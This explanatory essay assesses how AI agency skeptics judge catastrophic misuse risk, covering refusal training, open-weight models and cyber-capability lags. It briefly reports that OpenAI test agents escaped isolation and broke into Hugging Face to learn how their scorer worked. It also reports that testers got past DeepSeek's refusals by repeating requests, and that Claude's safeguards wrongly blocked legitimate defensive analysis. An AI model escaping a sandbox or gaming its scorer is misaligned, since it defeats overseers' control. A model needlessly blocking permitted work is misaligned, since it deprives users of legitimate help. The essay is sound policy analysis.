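# How skeptics of dangerous AI agents assess misuse by people

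## The skeptics and the misuse question

Researchers who study catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence (AI) worry about two routes to catastrophe. In the first, an AI system acts against the wishes of the people who built it or use it, and they cannot stop it. In the second, people use AI to cause harm on purpose. "Catastrophe" here means harm on the scale of mass death, societal breakdown or extinction, though authors differ on the exact threshold.

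Several prominent researchers, called agency skeptics here, doubt that current AI methods will yield dangerous general agents. They may well be right. But if no AI system ever becomes a dangerous agent, how much catastrophic risk remains from people using narrow AI skills to cause harm?

### Terms

*Misuse* is harm that a person intentionally causes using AI as a tool, as when a fraudster has a chatbot write a personal letter to each of a thousand pensioners. *Loss of control* is harm from an AI system that acts against the intent of its developer or user. An example is the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident of July 2026, which the Institute for Law & AI mentions in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*. According to an August 2026 investigation by METR, which evaluates AI models, supposedly isolated agents in a hacking test at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models,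 apparently to learn how the test's scorer worked.

A *narrow capability* is high skill in one domain without general competence, as in a program that finds flaws in software but can do little else. A *general agent* pursues goals across many domains with little human direction. If told to make money, it would found a company, hire staff and handle its taxes. Current systems sit between the two. Yann LeCun, one of the skeptics, observed in Fortune (2026) that they pass the bar exam and write code, yet nobody has a domestic robot. This unevenness is usually called *jaggedness*.

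*Uplift* is the increase AI provides in a person's ability to complete a harmful task. If 5 novices in 100 could complete a laboratory procedure without AI and 15 could with it, the uplift would be ten percentage points. *Marginal risk* is the risk AI adds beyond what existing tools, such as web search, already make possible. A chatbot that repeats an encyclopedia entry on a poison adds next to none. The two terms are easy to confuse, but marginal risk also depends on how many people attempt an attack and how much harm a success does, so the same uplift can add very little risk or a great deal. Suppose N people attempt an attack, AI raises each one's chance of success from p (with a search engine) to q, and a success does harm H. The marginal risk is then roughly N × (q − p) × H, and it is larger if easier attacks lead more people to try.

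The *offence-defence balance* is how much a capability helps attackers compared with defenders. For example, a program that finds software flaws can help a thief, but it can also help the manufacturer, who can run it first and fix the flaws. An *open-weight model* is one whose parameters anyone can download, change and run. A user can, for example, retrain it at home to stop refusing dangerous requests.

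### Who the skeptics are

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and his co-author Sayash Kapoor set out the *normal-technology view* in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They compare AI with electricity and the internet. They think it may transform the economy, but over decades, and that people can and should stay in charge of it. They consider the usual concept of superintelligence incoherent. As evidence that adoption is slow, they cite the electrification of factories, which took nearly 40 years after Edison's first central generating station to show up in productivity statistics. They also cite an August 2024 study in which 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours.

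"Skeptic" fits Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor loosely. They reject the label "AI skeptics" in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), with some reason, since they accept that capabilities will probably keep rising indefinitely. They think the limits lie mostly outside the model, in the slow work of turning capabilities into products and getting people to use them. They describe what they consider the median outcome and assign no probabilities to it. They also leave out military AI, which is a large omission for anyone interested in deliberate harm.

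LeCun doubts the technology itself. He is a Turing Award winner and a professor at New York University, and he left Meta in November 2025 to found a company, AMI Labs. Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots, lack what he calls a world model, which predicts how an imagined action would change the present state of the world. In a lecture in April, he said that an AI agent without one cannot foresee the results of its actions, which "might be dangerous", according to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026). In September he told an audience in Paris that LLMs are not a viable path to humanlike intelligence, and that a superior intelligence will probably emerge one day but not within three years, according to Alliancy's *les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine* (2026). He has a stake in this view because AMI Labs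 has raised over $1 billion to build world models instead.

Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, doubts that deep learning, the method behind nearly all current AI, is reliable or general. In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus argue that people mistake high benchmark scores, which developers can often game, for flexibility in the real world. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI with roughly human breadth.) Marcus does not find the unreliability reassuring. He said in Axios' *Gary Marcus says LLMs are a "dress rehearsal" for AGI* (2025) that one trouble with LLMs is that "you can't really align them", meaning that developers cannot make them dependably do what people want. He was calmer about extinction in CGTN's *ChatGPT's human extinction threat 'overblown'* (2023), where he said he was not that concerned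 "at least for now" because the scenarios were not concrete enough.

All of these skeptics disagree with the forecasters of the AI Futures Project, who wrote the scenario *AI 2027*. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the forecasters expect AI to start improving itself in a loop within two to ten years and to become capable enough to make today's arguments about what it cannot do irrelevant. A leap in model ability would be fairly direct evidence against LeCun's and Marcus's views. Narayanan and Kapoor say a new breakthrough should not make anyone doubt their view, but they concede in a footnote to *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that self-improving AI would make them more likely to be wrong.

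### A tool needs no goals of its own

Much of the argument over autonomous AI is about whether a machine could come to want something harmful. Misuse does not depend on the answer, because the harmful intent comes from a person. In *AI risk ≠ AGI risk* (March 2023), Marcus argued that an actor's intelligence matters less than its power, meaning what it can reach, since a fool with the nuclear codes could destroy the world. He could therefore doubt that LLMs lead to AGI and still worry about what criminals would do with them.

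Narayanan and Kapoor, too, say that power matters rather than intelligence. They define power as the ability to modify one's environment, and note that humans owe theirs to technology rather than biology. They use this to argue against the idea of a superintelligence that outclasses everyone, since people with AI tools would be powerful as well. But the argument has to apply to malicious people too. They do not deny this. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they say they are more concerned about people who use AI for their own ends, including terrorism and cyberwarfare.

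A person can also make up for an AI system's jaggedness by doing the steps it is bad at. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a plan has ten steps and every one must succeed. The system succeeds 90% of the time at each of eight steps, but only 10% of the time at each of the other two. Alone, it completes the plan about 0.4% of the time. If a person takes over the two weak steps and succeeds at each 90% of the time, the figure rises to 35%. A system that almost always fails on its own may therefore still be quite useful to someone who wants to misuse it.

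The example overstates the risk of a person working with an AI in two ways. It assumes that the person happens to be good at exactly the steps the AI is bad at. It also leaves out what the person could have done without AI. If he could already manage the other eight steps just as well with a textbook, the AI adds no risk.

### Which premises bear on misuse

A low estimate of AI catastrophe can rest on several different premises, and they do not all cover the same danger.

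| Premise | Mainly from | Bearing on loss of control | Bearing on misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models lack general competence | LeCun, Marcus | Strong | Partial: a person can fill the gaps |
| Organisations adopt AI slowly | Narayanan and Kapoor | Moderate | Weak, and it may slow defenders |
| People keep control of AI systems | Narayanan and Kapoor | Strong | Weak: the person in control may be the attacker |
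| Defences hold | Narayanan and Kapoor | Strong | Strong |

An AI system's lack of general competence does protect against misuse when the attacker is weak at the same step as the system. This is most plausible for attacks that require physical work. LeCun said at Brown University that current systems are "completely helpless when it comes to the physical world". If he is right, that is some reassurance about pathogens, which somebody has to grow and handle, but hardly any about malicious software. Even with pathogens, a system may not need physical abilities if it can patiently instruct a person who does the work, and only experiments can show how much this instruction helps.

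Slow adoption matters to loss of control because it delays organisations from putting AI agents in charge of anything important. It matters little to misuse, as the skeptics themselves acknowledge. In *AI as Normal Technology*, the newsletter that grew out of the essay, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) write that their case about jobs rests on the speed of adoption, while their case about misuse depends on the offence-defence balance and on resilience, a society's capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. They note that an attacker does not have to wait for an organisation to change its habits. They were answering the journalist Derek Thompson, who accepts what they say about jobs but rejects what they say about risk, two positions that are consistent with each other.

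Adoption figures also describe averages, which can hide the exceptional users on whom misuse depends. Even if most adults use AI for a small fraction of their working hours, a few dozen dangerous people could be using it all day. Defenders are mostly organisations, such as hospitals, water companies and government departments, so whatever slows adoption in general may slow them in particular. Criminals also need time to learn, however, and may not get the most out of a new model in its first week. Narayanan and Kapoor complained in 2025 of a "striking dearth of knowledge" about how criminals use AI.

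Narayanan and Kapoor also list techniques for human control of AI, most of them familiar from other branches of engineering: audits, live monitoring, circuit breakers that halt a system past some threshold, and "least privilege", which means giving a program access only to what its task requires. They think these can keep AI systems under control even if nobody solves the harder problem of giving the systems good values. These techniques are relevant to an agent that strays from its instructions, but they do little about a person who gives it harmful ones, and a more obedient system is a better tool for that person. The exception is control by the company that runs the model, which can watch for abuse and close accounts, though no company can cut off someone who has downloaded an open-weight model.

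The remaining premise concerns defences, and the argument depends mostly on it. Narayanan and Kapoor want to put defences mainly where attacks land or where attackers get their materials, rather than in the model, and they expect the same defences to help against misaligned AI. Whether these are good enough depends on how well email filters, software repairs and the screening of orders for dangerous materials work, and doubts about machine agency don't settle that. An agency skeptic who reaches a low estimate from the first three premises has mostly estimated the risk of losing control.

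### Why cyberattack blurs the line

The distinction between a person with a tool and an autonomous agent works well enough for a poisoner who consults a chatbot. It works less well for computer intrusion, where one person may be able to set an agent to find a target, look for a flaw, write code to exploit it, break in and copy the files. This is misuse because the person chooses the goal, but the agent does nearly everything else. Agency skeptics doubt that an AI system can act at length without supervision, so their doubts bear on this kind of misuse. The Hugging Face break-in would also have been misuse if somebody at OpenAI had ordered it.

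Tests can help show how far agents can already do this. *Holy Mythos*, an early account by jessleao, reports that engineers at the AI company Anthropic with no formal security training asked its Mythos model one evening to find flaws that let an outsider run code on someone else's machine, and had complete, working exploits by morning. This is a newsletter's second-hand account of a company's own staff, and a working exploit is only one part of an attack.

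The skeptics have conceded some points about what agents can do in software. In May 2026 Google claimed that a team of its agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for about $900. Kapoor and Narayanan, writing with three colleagues, criticized the claim because the "single prompt" was many thousands of lines long and Google had released neither the code nor the logs. But they accepted that evidence was mounting that agents can work on certain kinds of tasks for very long periods, with little or no human help, without getting stuck.

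Hacking looks like one of those tasks, and the normal-technology view itself helps to explain why. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI progresses slowly where developers cannot easily simulate the task and mistakes have serious consequences. Their example is the self-driving car, which needed more than two decades of cautious road experience, whereas a chess program could teach itself in hours. An attacker can often practise in private on a copy of the target's software, and when an attempt fails, someone else usually suffers the consequences.

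A criminal can also tolerate a failure rate that no business would. An agent that succeeds once in a hundred tries is useless to a travel agency, but a criminal who points it at 500 unrelated targets has a better than 99% chance of getting into at least one, if the attempts are independent (1 − 0.99^500 ≈ 0.993). Real attempts are not independent, since a single software repair can close the same hole on all 500 machines and early failures may alert the defenders. One such break-in would also not be a catastrophe. Catastrophic harm would probably require a particular target, such as a power grid, and an attacker who needs that target can't substitute an easier one.

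## The normal-technology argument for defending society rather than restricting AI

In the second half of their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that nobody can build a capable model that criminals are unable to use, and that laws meant to keep such models out of criminals' hands would also fail. They therefore want governments to focus on protecting what criminals attack, so that more attacks fail and the ones that succeed do less damage.

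### Harm depends on context

The usual defence against misuse is refusal training. Developers have people and other models rate a model's answers, and adjust the model until it refuses requests that look harmful. Narayanan and Kapoor call this extremely brittle, and they do not expect better training to fix it because they think the model lacks the information it would need to identify misuse.

Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of phishing, in which an attacker uses deceptive emails to trick employees of a large company. His software scans social media profiles, picks out people who have posted personal details, writes each of them a personal message, and uses the passwords it collects to get into accounts. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, none of these tasks is malicious in itself. The harm comes from how the attacker combines them, and only his own code contains the combination. The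 model receives only a request for a persuasive email, which doesn't indicate whether the person asking works in marketing or fraud.

They overstate this a little, since logging in with stolen passwords is malicious however it is described. But they seem right about the other steps, and an attacker hardly needs a language model for that one.

A developer who wants to stop fraud must either block many innocent requests or let the model serve fraudsters. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model receives a million requests for persuasive emails, a thousand of them from fraudsters. If a filter blocks 90% of the fraudulent requests and 5% of the honest ones, it stops 900 fraudulent requests and 49,950 honest ones, so about 98% of the requests it blocks are innocent. The 90% figure is optimistic, because an honest request and a fraudulent one can be word for word the same.

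Narayanan and Kapoor argue against fixing this by giving the model more information about the user, such as their employer or search history. They say it would violate the principle of least privilege and expose a great deal of personal data to theft.

They want developers to keep refusal training. It has reduced harmful and biased answers, and they accept that it slows down casual wrongdoers. They only deny that it can be the main protection against misuse.

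In 2026, safeguards on AI models both failed to stop hacking requests and blocked legitimate defensive work. DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, occasionally refused hacking tasks, but testers at the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, got past the refusals by repeating the request a few times, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026). CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* (2026) describes the opposite error. When Hugging Face investigated the break-in by OpenAI's agents, it tried to use Anthropic's Claude models to analyze the attackers' code, but their safeguards wrongly flagged this as an attack and blocked it, so Hugging Face used open-weight models instead. The victim had reason to make much the same request as an attacker. The DeepSeek result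 is weaker evidence, because it shows that the safeguards on one lightly guarded model are easy to get past, and other developers may guard theirs much better.

### Requests with few harmless uses

Phishing is a favourable example for Narayanan and Kapoor, because a persuasive email is among the most ordinary things to request. By contrast, almost nobody outside a small group of researchers has a good reason to ask how to make a named virus spread more easily between people. The wording of that request supplies most of the context that a phishing request leaves out.

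Whether a refusal is worthwhile also depends on what is at stake. Let p be the share of requests with a given wording that come from people who intend harm, H the expected harm if one of those people gets an answer, and B the benefit that an honest person loses through a refusal. Refusing does more good than harm when

p × H > (1 − p) × B.

Suppose, using made-up values, that one in a thousand requests for a persuasive email comes from a fraudster, that each answer to him costs his victims £500 on average, and that a refusal costs an honest marketer £1 of his time. The expected harm from answering a request is then £0.50, and the expected cost of refusing is about £1, so the model should write the email. Now suppose that only one in 100,000 people who ask about the virus is dangerous, but that an answer to him adds a 1 in 10,000 chance of a pandemic costing £10 trillion. The expected harm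 is then £1 billion for each answer to a dangerous person, or £10,000 per request. Few people who are curious about viruses would lose that much from a refusal. A vaccine researcher might, but the company could check who she is and give her access.

Narayanan and Kapoor distrust calculations like this because nobody knows the probabilities. The virus figures are guesses, but even if the expected harm were a hundred times smaller, refusing most of the people who ask would still be sensible. The context argument shows that wording often reveals little about intent, but not that refusal is pointless where the wording reveals a lot or the possible harm is enormous.

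One possible reply from Narayanan and Kapoor is that an attacker could break the request into smaller questions that each look innocent, as in the phishing attack. But the attacker would have to know which questions to ask. A trained virologist probably would, while a novice, who stands to gain most from the model's help, often wouldn't.

He could also disguise the request, for example as part of a novel. If refusals are as brittle as Narayanan and Kapoor believe, this will often work, and the refusal will only delay him by an afternoon. That delay will not deter someone who has planned a massacre for years, but someone acting on impulse may give up.

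The company that runs the model can also look beyond a single request. Even if a question seems innocent on its own, the company can see that the same account has asked forty related ones over a month. Anthropic announced in 2026 that people had used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development". It banned the accounts and reported them, which CBS News attributes partly to Anthropic running its models on a closed system. Saxe (2026), in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, expects attackers not to rely heavily on closed models because dedicated teams watch for them. Narayanan and Kapoor write mostly as if the choice were between putting defenses in the model and putting them where the attack lands, but the company is in between and has some of the context that the model lacks.

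None of this works on an open-weight model, so how much it helps for a model to refuse dangerous requests depends a good deal on whether an attacker can download another model that is nearly as capable.

### Defending the place where the attack lands

Narayanan and Kapoor would counter phishing with email scanning and filtering, browsers that protect users from malicious websites, operating systems that prevent unauthorised access, and staff training. Engineers developed these defences over decades to stop human fraudsters, and they work no matter who or what wrote the email. Narayanan and Kapoor also want stronger programmes for finding software flaws, to defend against cyberattacks more generally. They would deal with biological weapons at the point where someone has to buy the materials.

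Narayanan and Kapoor do not put it quite this way, but the context argument gives a good reason to prefer such defences, because the defender often has the information that the model lacked. An email provider may see that the same message went to 4,000 addresses in an hour and links to a website registered yesterday. A company that sells synthetic DNA sees which sequence the customer wants and where to send it.

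The effects of several layers of defence can also multiply. If a filter stops 99% of phishing emails, the browser stops 90% of the rest, and account security stops 90% of what remains, one email in 10,000 succeeds. This assumes that the layers fail independently, which is not entirely true. But if AI lets fraudsters send ten times as many emails of the same quality, ten times as many will succeed unless the defences improve.

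Narayanan and Kapoor expect the defences to improve because defenders can use AI too. They mention AI tools that find flaws in open-source software, screen DNA orders for dangerous sequences and spot coordinated propaganda. They therefore think restricting models can backfire. If developers make their models useless at finding bugs, defenders lose the tool, while determined attackers can train their own models.

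Most of the evidence for the normal-technology argument comes from attacks that society could recover from. Email filters became good because a vast number of phishing emails got through and engineers learned from them. The victims mostly lost money. This is a fair reason to expect defences against AI-written phishing to catch up too, but a much weaker reason to expect the same for an attack that could kill millions of people the first time it works, because defenders would not get decades of practice against it.

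Downstream defence also requires defenders who can pay for it. A few large companies with excellent engineers handle most of the world's email, but no comparable companies handle every town's water supply.

### The case against nonproliferation

Nonproliferation policies include export controls on chips, licences for building or distributing powerful models, and bans on open-weight release. Narayanan and Kapoor object to these policies on practical and structural grounds.

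The practical objection to restricting AI is that the knowledge needed to build it has already spread. Many organisations publish their code, data and training methods. A state or a rich company can easily afford to train a leading model, and better algorithms and cheaper hardware keep lowering the price for everyone else. Criminals can ignore licensing rules. Governments could watch the data centres where developers train large models, but they would have to watch more of them as training gets cheaper. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that nonproliferation would require unprecedented international cooperation and increasingly draconian enforcement.

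The normal-technology argument is convincing for any fixed level of ability, because a much cheaper model will probably be able to do whatever a model can do today within a few years. It is less convincing for the newest abilities, which only a few companies have at any given time. Restricting those could be a reasonable way to delay their spread, though a poor way to prevent it permanently, and the restrictions would have to move on to the next model after a while.

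Narayanan and Kapoor object that restricting AI makes society fragile. If only a few companies may build powerful models, thousands of products will depend on the same ones, and a flaw in one model will affect every product built on it. They compare this with the 2000s, when so many computers ran Microsoft Windows that a single worm, a program that copies itself between computers, could infect a great many of them. They also worry that if a thief leaked a model's parameters or an adversary learned to train its own model, a society that had relied on restriction would have few other defenses. Safety research would suffer too, since only the employees of a few companies could study the best models closely.

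A government could avoid some of this by restricting very little. Withholding the handful of models best at hacking or virology would leave plenty of competition in customer service and translation. The government could also repair hospital computers while restricting a model. Narayanan and Kapoor worry that in practice the restriction would draw attention away from the repairs. They may be right about how politicians behave, but that doesn't mean the two policies themselves conflict.

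"AI as Normal Technology" proposes resilience instead of nonproliferation. This includes both preparations that make harm less likely after a shock and measures that limit the damage. The paper sorts its proposals into four groups.

| Group | Examples | If AI turns out not to be a normal technology |
|---|---|---|
| Strengthening society in general | A free press, fair labour markets | Still useful |
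| Groundwork for defences | Research on AI risks, transparency from developers, technical expertise in government | Still useful |
| Specific defences | Early warning systems, incentives for defenders to adopt AI, incident reporting, protection for whistleblowers | Still useful |
| Wide access and competition | Open model releases, AI widely available for defence, several regulators instead of one | Could make a superintelligent AI harder to control |

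The specific defences provide most of the protection against catastrophic misuse. A free press is valuable, but it will not stop a virus. Narayanan and Kapoor consider only the wide-access measures risky, and they recommend that governments pursue them cautiously and be ready to change course.

"AI as Normal Technology" lists open-weight release among the measures that promote resilience, but also gives it, along with the theft of a model's parameters, as an example of a shock that resilience is supposed to absorb. Both can be true, since a release helps defenders and attackers at once, but one has to work out who benefits more before calling openness a defence.

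### The exchange with Derek Thompson

In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, published in May, Thompson (2026) praised the original essay as among the wisest writing on AI and agreed that much of the evidence so far fits it. He accepted that a new technology normally sets off a contest between offence and defence, such as the one between locks and lockpicks, which normally ends in a new balance. But he also asked what would follow if the view were wrong.

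Kapoor and Narayanan answered Thompson in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. By their account, Thompson thinks AI develops dangerous abilities that even its developers do not foresee, so the history of earlier technologies is a poor guide. He concludes that AI is abnormal and associates that view with "extraordinary regulations" that would keep companies from selling products the government considers too dangerous.

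They reply that he never says exactly what the regulations would be, so they define "extraordinary" themselves. An intervention is more extraordinary if it responds to harm that has not happened yet, if it restricts people who are not causing the harm, and if it bypasses the normal lawmaking process, for example through an emergency order. On this scale, asking companies to have their models tested before release is fairly mild. They also call the American export controls on chips modest. A licensing system under which the government decides who may publish a model would be near the extraordinary end.

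Proponents of the normal-technology view compare AI with nuclear weapons. Stopping the spread of nuclear weapons took treaties, inspectors, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military force, and it was possible only because a bomb requires enriched uranium, which is hard to make. They argue that AI has no such bottleneck, and that the rules would have to keep expanding to cover new models and technologies. They ask supporters of restriction where they would stop, and whether they would ban open-weight models or control where AI researchers may travel.

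History gives some support to skeptics who would rather defend society against misuse than restrict AI. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, Senator Feinstein introduced a bill whose first draft would have made it a crime to put bomb-making information on the internet. Congress narrowed it to cover only people who knowingly helped a crime. The American government also restricted the export of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Courts and later administrations undid those rules, and encryption went on to make online banking and shopping possible.

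The cases of encryption and bomb recipes show that governments sometimes overreact to a new technology. But they are weak evidence that it would be an overreaction to withhold a model that really could help someone start a pandemic. Encryption mainly protects people, and a bomb recipe usually threatens a building rather than a country.

Attackers don't have to wait for organisations to adopt AI, as the reply concedes, so keeping the risk low depends on the offence-defence balance and resilience. Kapoor and Narayanan think AI could upset the balance in computer security for a time, as the internet once did, when 15-year-olds could bring down leading online shops and search engines. They expect real risk for schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies, which are poorly defended now. They call the US government's record on resilience underwhelming and blame decades of accumulated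 veto points and procedure. Even where both sides of the AI debate agree, as on transparency and legal protection for safety researchers, they had yet to see concrete federal action.

In the original essay, Narayanan and Kapoor said that "AI is normal technology" was a description, a prediction and a prescription. For jobs, the prediction matters most, because they expect adoption to be slow whether or not anyone wants it to be. For misuse, they rely much more on the prescription, arguing that the risk will stay low provided that governments build the defences. Someone who expects governments not to build them could accept nearly every argument in the essay and still think the risk is fairly high.

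The risk of misuse might also be low because very few people want to kill on a mass scale, and because some weapons are hard to make even with excellent instructions. Both points may well be true, but neither depends on AI being a normal technology.

Kapoor and Narayanan also hold the two policies to somewhat different standards. They reject nonproliferation because governments could not enforce it, but they favour resilience even though they admit that governments have neglected it. If government incompetence counts against nonproliferation, it should also count against resilience.

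"AI as Normal Technology" reasonably argues that defending society and restricting AI fail differently. If a government meant to secure 1,000 hospitals and secured 600, those 600 are safer. If it meant to keep a model secret and the model leaks, the restriction has failed everywhere at once. The paper says that a single advance that makes training cheaper could undo nonproliferation, and that the damage would be greater if nobody had prepared for it.

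This is a good argument for starting to defend the hospitals, but it gives little reason not to keep the model secret for as long as possible too.

### What a few months are worth

Kapoor and Narayanan say that nonproliferation can delay the spread of advanced AI by a few months at most, because open-weight models follow closely behind the best closed ones. Two groups measured the gap in 2026 and got similar figures.

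Edwards and Emberson at Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, published *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* in May. They used an index that combines scores from many benchmarks. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, they took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which it would have matched the best model of any kind. The gap averaged four months, compared with their earlier average of three months for January 2023 to October 2025.

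The method favors open-weight models. The scores are uncertain, so Edwards and Emberson recalculated them many times from random resamples of the benchmark results. They counted an open-weight model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of those recalculations. When they required its best-estimate score to be strictly higher, the gap grew to six months. They add that the true gap may be larger, because open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests and companies sometimes don't release their best models. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, suggests that the gap is almost twice as large as public benchmarks indicate, though part of that difference may arise because outside companies host the open-weight models less well than their developers do.

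AISI looked only at hacking, which is more relevant to misuse than general ability. It compared two Chinese open-weight models with earlier closed ones. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. On longer simulated attacks, it matched only Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. The lag was therefore four months on the short tasks and nearly seven on the long ones, down from the six to ten months AISI had measured for models released between January and September 2025. The open-weight models were also cheaper to run. A long simulated attack cost about $85 with either Claude model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although DeepSeek's model was noticeably worse at these attacks.

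AISI warns that its measurement of the past lag does not predict whether open-weight models will repeat the large jump that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026. If the lag held, they would do so between August and November. An early sign that the jump was hard to copy came in late July. UK AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested Kimi K3, then the best open-weight model at hacking, on 41 flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 never gained the ability to run its own code, while the best closed models gained it for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. This result fits a lag of four to seven months, but it would also fit a longer one.

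A model's absolute level of skill also matters, along with the size of the gap. Kimi K3 was well behind, yet in one of ten attempts it took over a simulated company network from start to finish, though the network was weakly defended and unmonitored. If that level of skill is already enough for an attacker's purpose, the existence of better models does not help the victim.

So restriction might give defenders a lead of four months, seven, or perhaps somewhat more. The value of that lead depends on how quickly they work. Suppose a company uses a restricted model to find flaws in widely used software and releases the repairs immediately, and users install them at a steady rate. If half of the remaining users install the repair every two months, 25% of the machines are still exposed after four months and about 9% after seven. If half of them install it every twelve months, 79% are exposed after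 four months and 67% after seven. (The exposed share is 2^(−L/h), where L is the lead in months and h is the number of months in which half of the remaining users install the repair.) The same lead might be very valuable to users of a web browser that updates itself and nearly useless to a hospital with twenty-year-old machines.

This supports Kapoor and Narayanan's view that resilience is more urgent than restriction, since a lead helps little if people do nothing with it. It also suggests that restriction and resilience work better together than separately. Kapoor and Narayanan partly agree. In their reply for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they write that testing before release could help by giving defenders more time to prepare, and that limiting access to advanced systems might be useful in the short run. They disagree mainly with people who want to make the restriction permanent.

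Some early evidence on how defenders cope under pressure comes from October 2026, when researchers disclosed so many critical software flaws that the month became known as "Black October". Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, calls it the moment when the cyber risks of AI began to materialise. His best guess is that more people and money are now going into repairs, and he takes reports of overworked security teams as a sign that the system is working. He may be right, but security teams would probably also be overworked shortly before the system failed, and Lambert expects the surge in new flaws to take a long time to level off.

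### Whether to publish the weights

The case for withholding a dangerous open-weight model begins with the fact that, as AISI notes, the developer can't improve its safeguards or withdraw it after releasing the weights.

The advice to pursue open release cautiously and be ready to change course has a problem, because a government that regrets an open release cannot undo it the way it could repeal a tax. It can only prevent the next one. To be meaningful, caution therefore has to come before release, which makes it precautionary in the sense that Kapoor and Narayanan find suspect.

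Their answer is partly that restrictions are hard to enforce. To keep dangerous abilities out of reach, they argue, a government would have to control open-weight models everywhere, then paid access to closed ones, and eventually what researchers may publish. Khawam (2026) is a little more hopeful in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*. He agrees that developers lose control of a model once they publish it, but thinks export controls can still work if governments apply them at the right chokepoints.

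Their answer also concerns who benefits, and many companies agree with them. In July 2026 more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, signed a letter urging governments not to prohibit open-weight models. The companies acknowledged "real and distinct risks" but argued that defenders need models comparable to those attackers use. Hugging Face's experience supports this argument. Most of these companies also have money at stake. Nvidia, for example, sells the chips on which people run such models. Anthropic, which did not sign, has a financial interest on the other side because it sells access to closed models. Its head of international business says open-weight models carry "more risk by definition", according to Cybernews' *Open models promise cheaper AI. But can they keep it secure?* (2026).

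Saxe makes a good case for openness in computer security. Defenders far outnumber attackers, have more computing power, and control the software under attack, so they can check it before they release it. He also observes that attackers have had AI systems that can write deceptive messages for several years and have not revolutionised their methods. Yet he notes that attackers can make an open-weight model more useful to them than a closed one by removing its safety training and training it further for attacks. He uses this to show that restricting closed models achieves little, but it could just as well be a reason to hold back the open-weight ones.

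The argument that defenders need the same tools also works much better for software than for biology. When a program finds a flaw in software, the defender learns what to repair. Defenders gain much less from a model's explanation of how to make a virus more contagious, because people can't be patched like software. The explanation might help someone design a vaccine or a screening test, but the people who do that work are few enough for a company to check individually. So one can favour the open release of a model that is good at finding bugs and oppose the release of one that is equally good at enhancing viruses. Narayanan and Kapoor count even removing such knowledge from a model as nonproliferation, which they reject with only "limited exceptions", but an exception would be sensible here.

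Their claim that restriction is infeasible looks weaker than it did in 2025, because the main suppliers of open-weight models have begun to restrict themselves. *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* (Ding and Anderson, 2026) reports that Alibaba released its latest Qwen model without the weights and that Tencent and Moonshot reduced their models' hacking abilities. China's Ministry of Commerce has proposed an export ban on AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure. According to the Bulgarian news report *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността* (2026), DeepSeek has announced that it may withhold the weights of any model at or beyond the frontier in a dangerous area, unless its own analysis documents a margin of safety.

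These are early steps, and some are only proposals. DeepSeek would be judging its own safety margin. The same Bulgarian report cites a count of 857 models from nine leading Chinese companies, only 3.6% of which came with published safety test results. The Chinese government may also care more about keeping a strategic advantage than about protecting foreign hospitals. Still, restriction may need less international cooperation than the unprecedented level Narayanan and Kapoor expected if only a few companies make the best open-weight models and their own government wants them to stop.

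One of those companies, Z.AI, also tried a middle course between publishing a model and withholding it. Ding and Anderson describe how it carried out security reviews and alerted organisations to flaws in their systems before it released the weights of GLM-5.3 in August 2026. This gave the organisations a head start on repairs.

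## What Yann LeCun and Gary Marcus say about misuse

Yann LeCun favors publishing the weights of large language models (LLMs), while Gary Marcus finds it terrifying that one company can make that decision for everybody. They disagree even though both have called LLMs an off-ramp from the road to humanlike intelligence, and both say that developers cannot fully control them. So you cannot infer what someone thinks about misuse from the fact that he is an agency skeptic.

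LeCun and Marcus have made their case mostly in interviews, speeches and blog posts. These are good evidence of what each man believed at the time, but weaker evidence of what criminals will do, since neither is an expert on crime. After a 2024 podcast with LeCun, NonZero Newsletter questioned whether his brilliance extends far enough beyond his technical field for people to trust his judgment of how AI will play out, and the same question could be asked about Marcus.

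### Do criminals have the means?

In 2023 LeCun was chief AI scientist at Meta, which had begun to give away its AI models. He said in a TIME interview that year, *Yann LeCun*, that open models had been around for several years and that nobody had used them on a massive scale for disinformation, cyberattacks or the design of lethal pathogens. He compared such fears to the plots of James Bond villains. His point was reasonable for the models of the time, but they were much weaker than today's, so attackers had less reason to use them.

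That December, LeCun told Wired that to exploit open-source AI, terrorists would need "2,000 GPUs somewhere that nobody can detect", as well as enough money and talent, according to Business Insider. (GPUs are the chips that do most of the computation in AI.) He added that not even China had them, because of the American embargo.

Two thousand GPUs is a plausible number for a group training its own model. But the worry about open-weight models is that a company has already trained them, so criminals only have to run them and perhaps adapt them.

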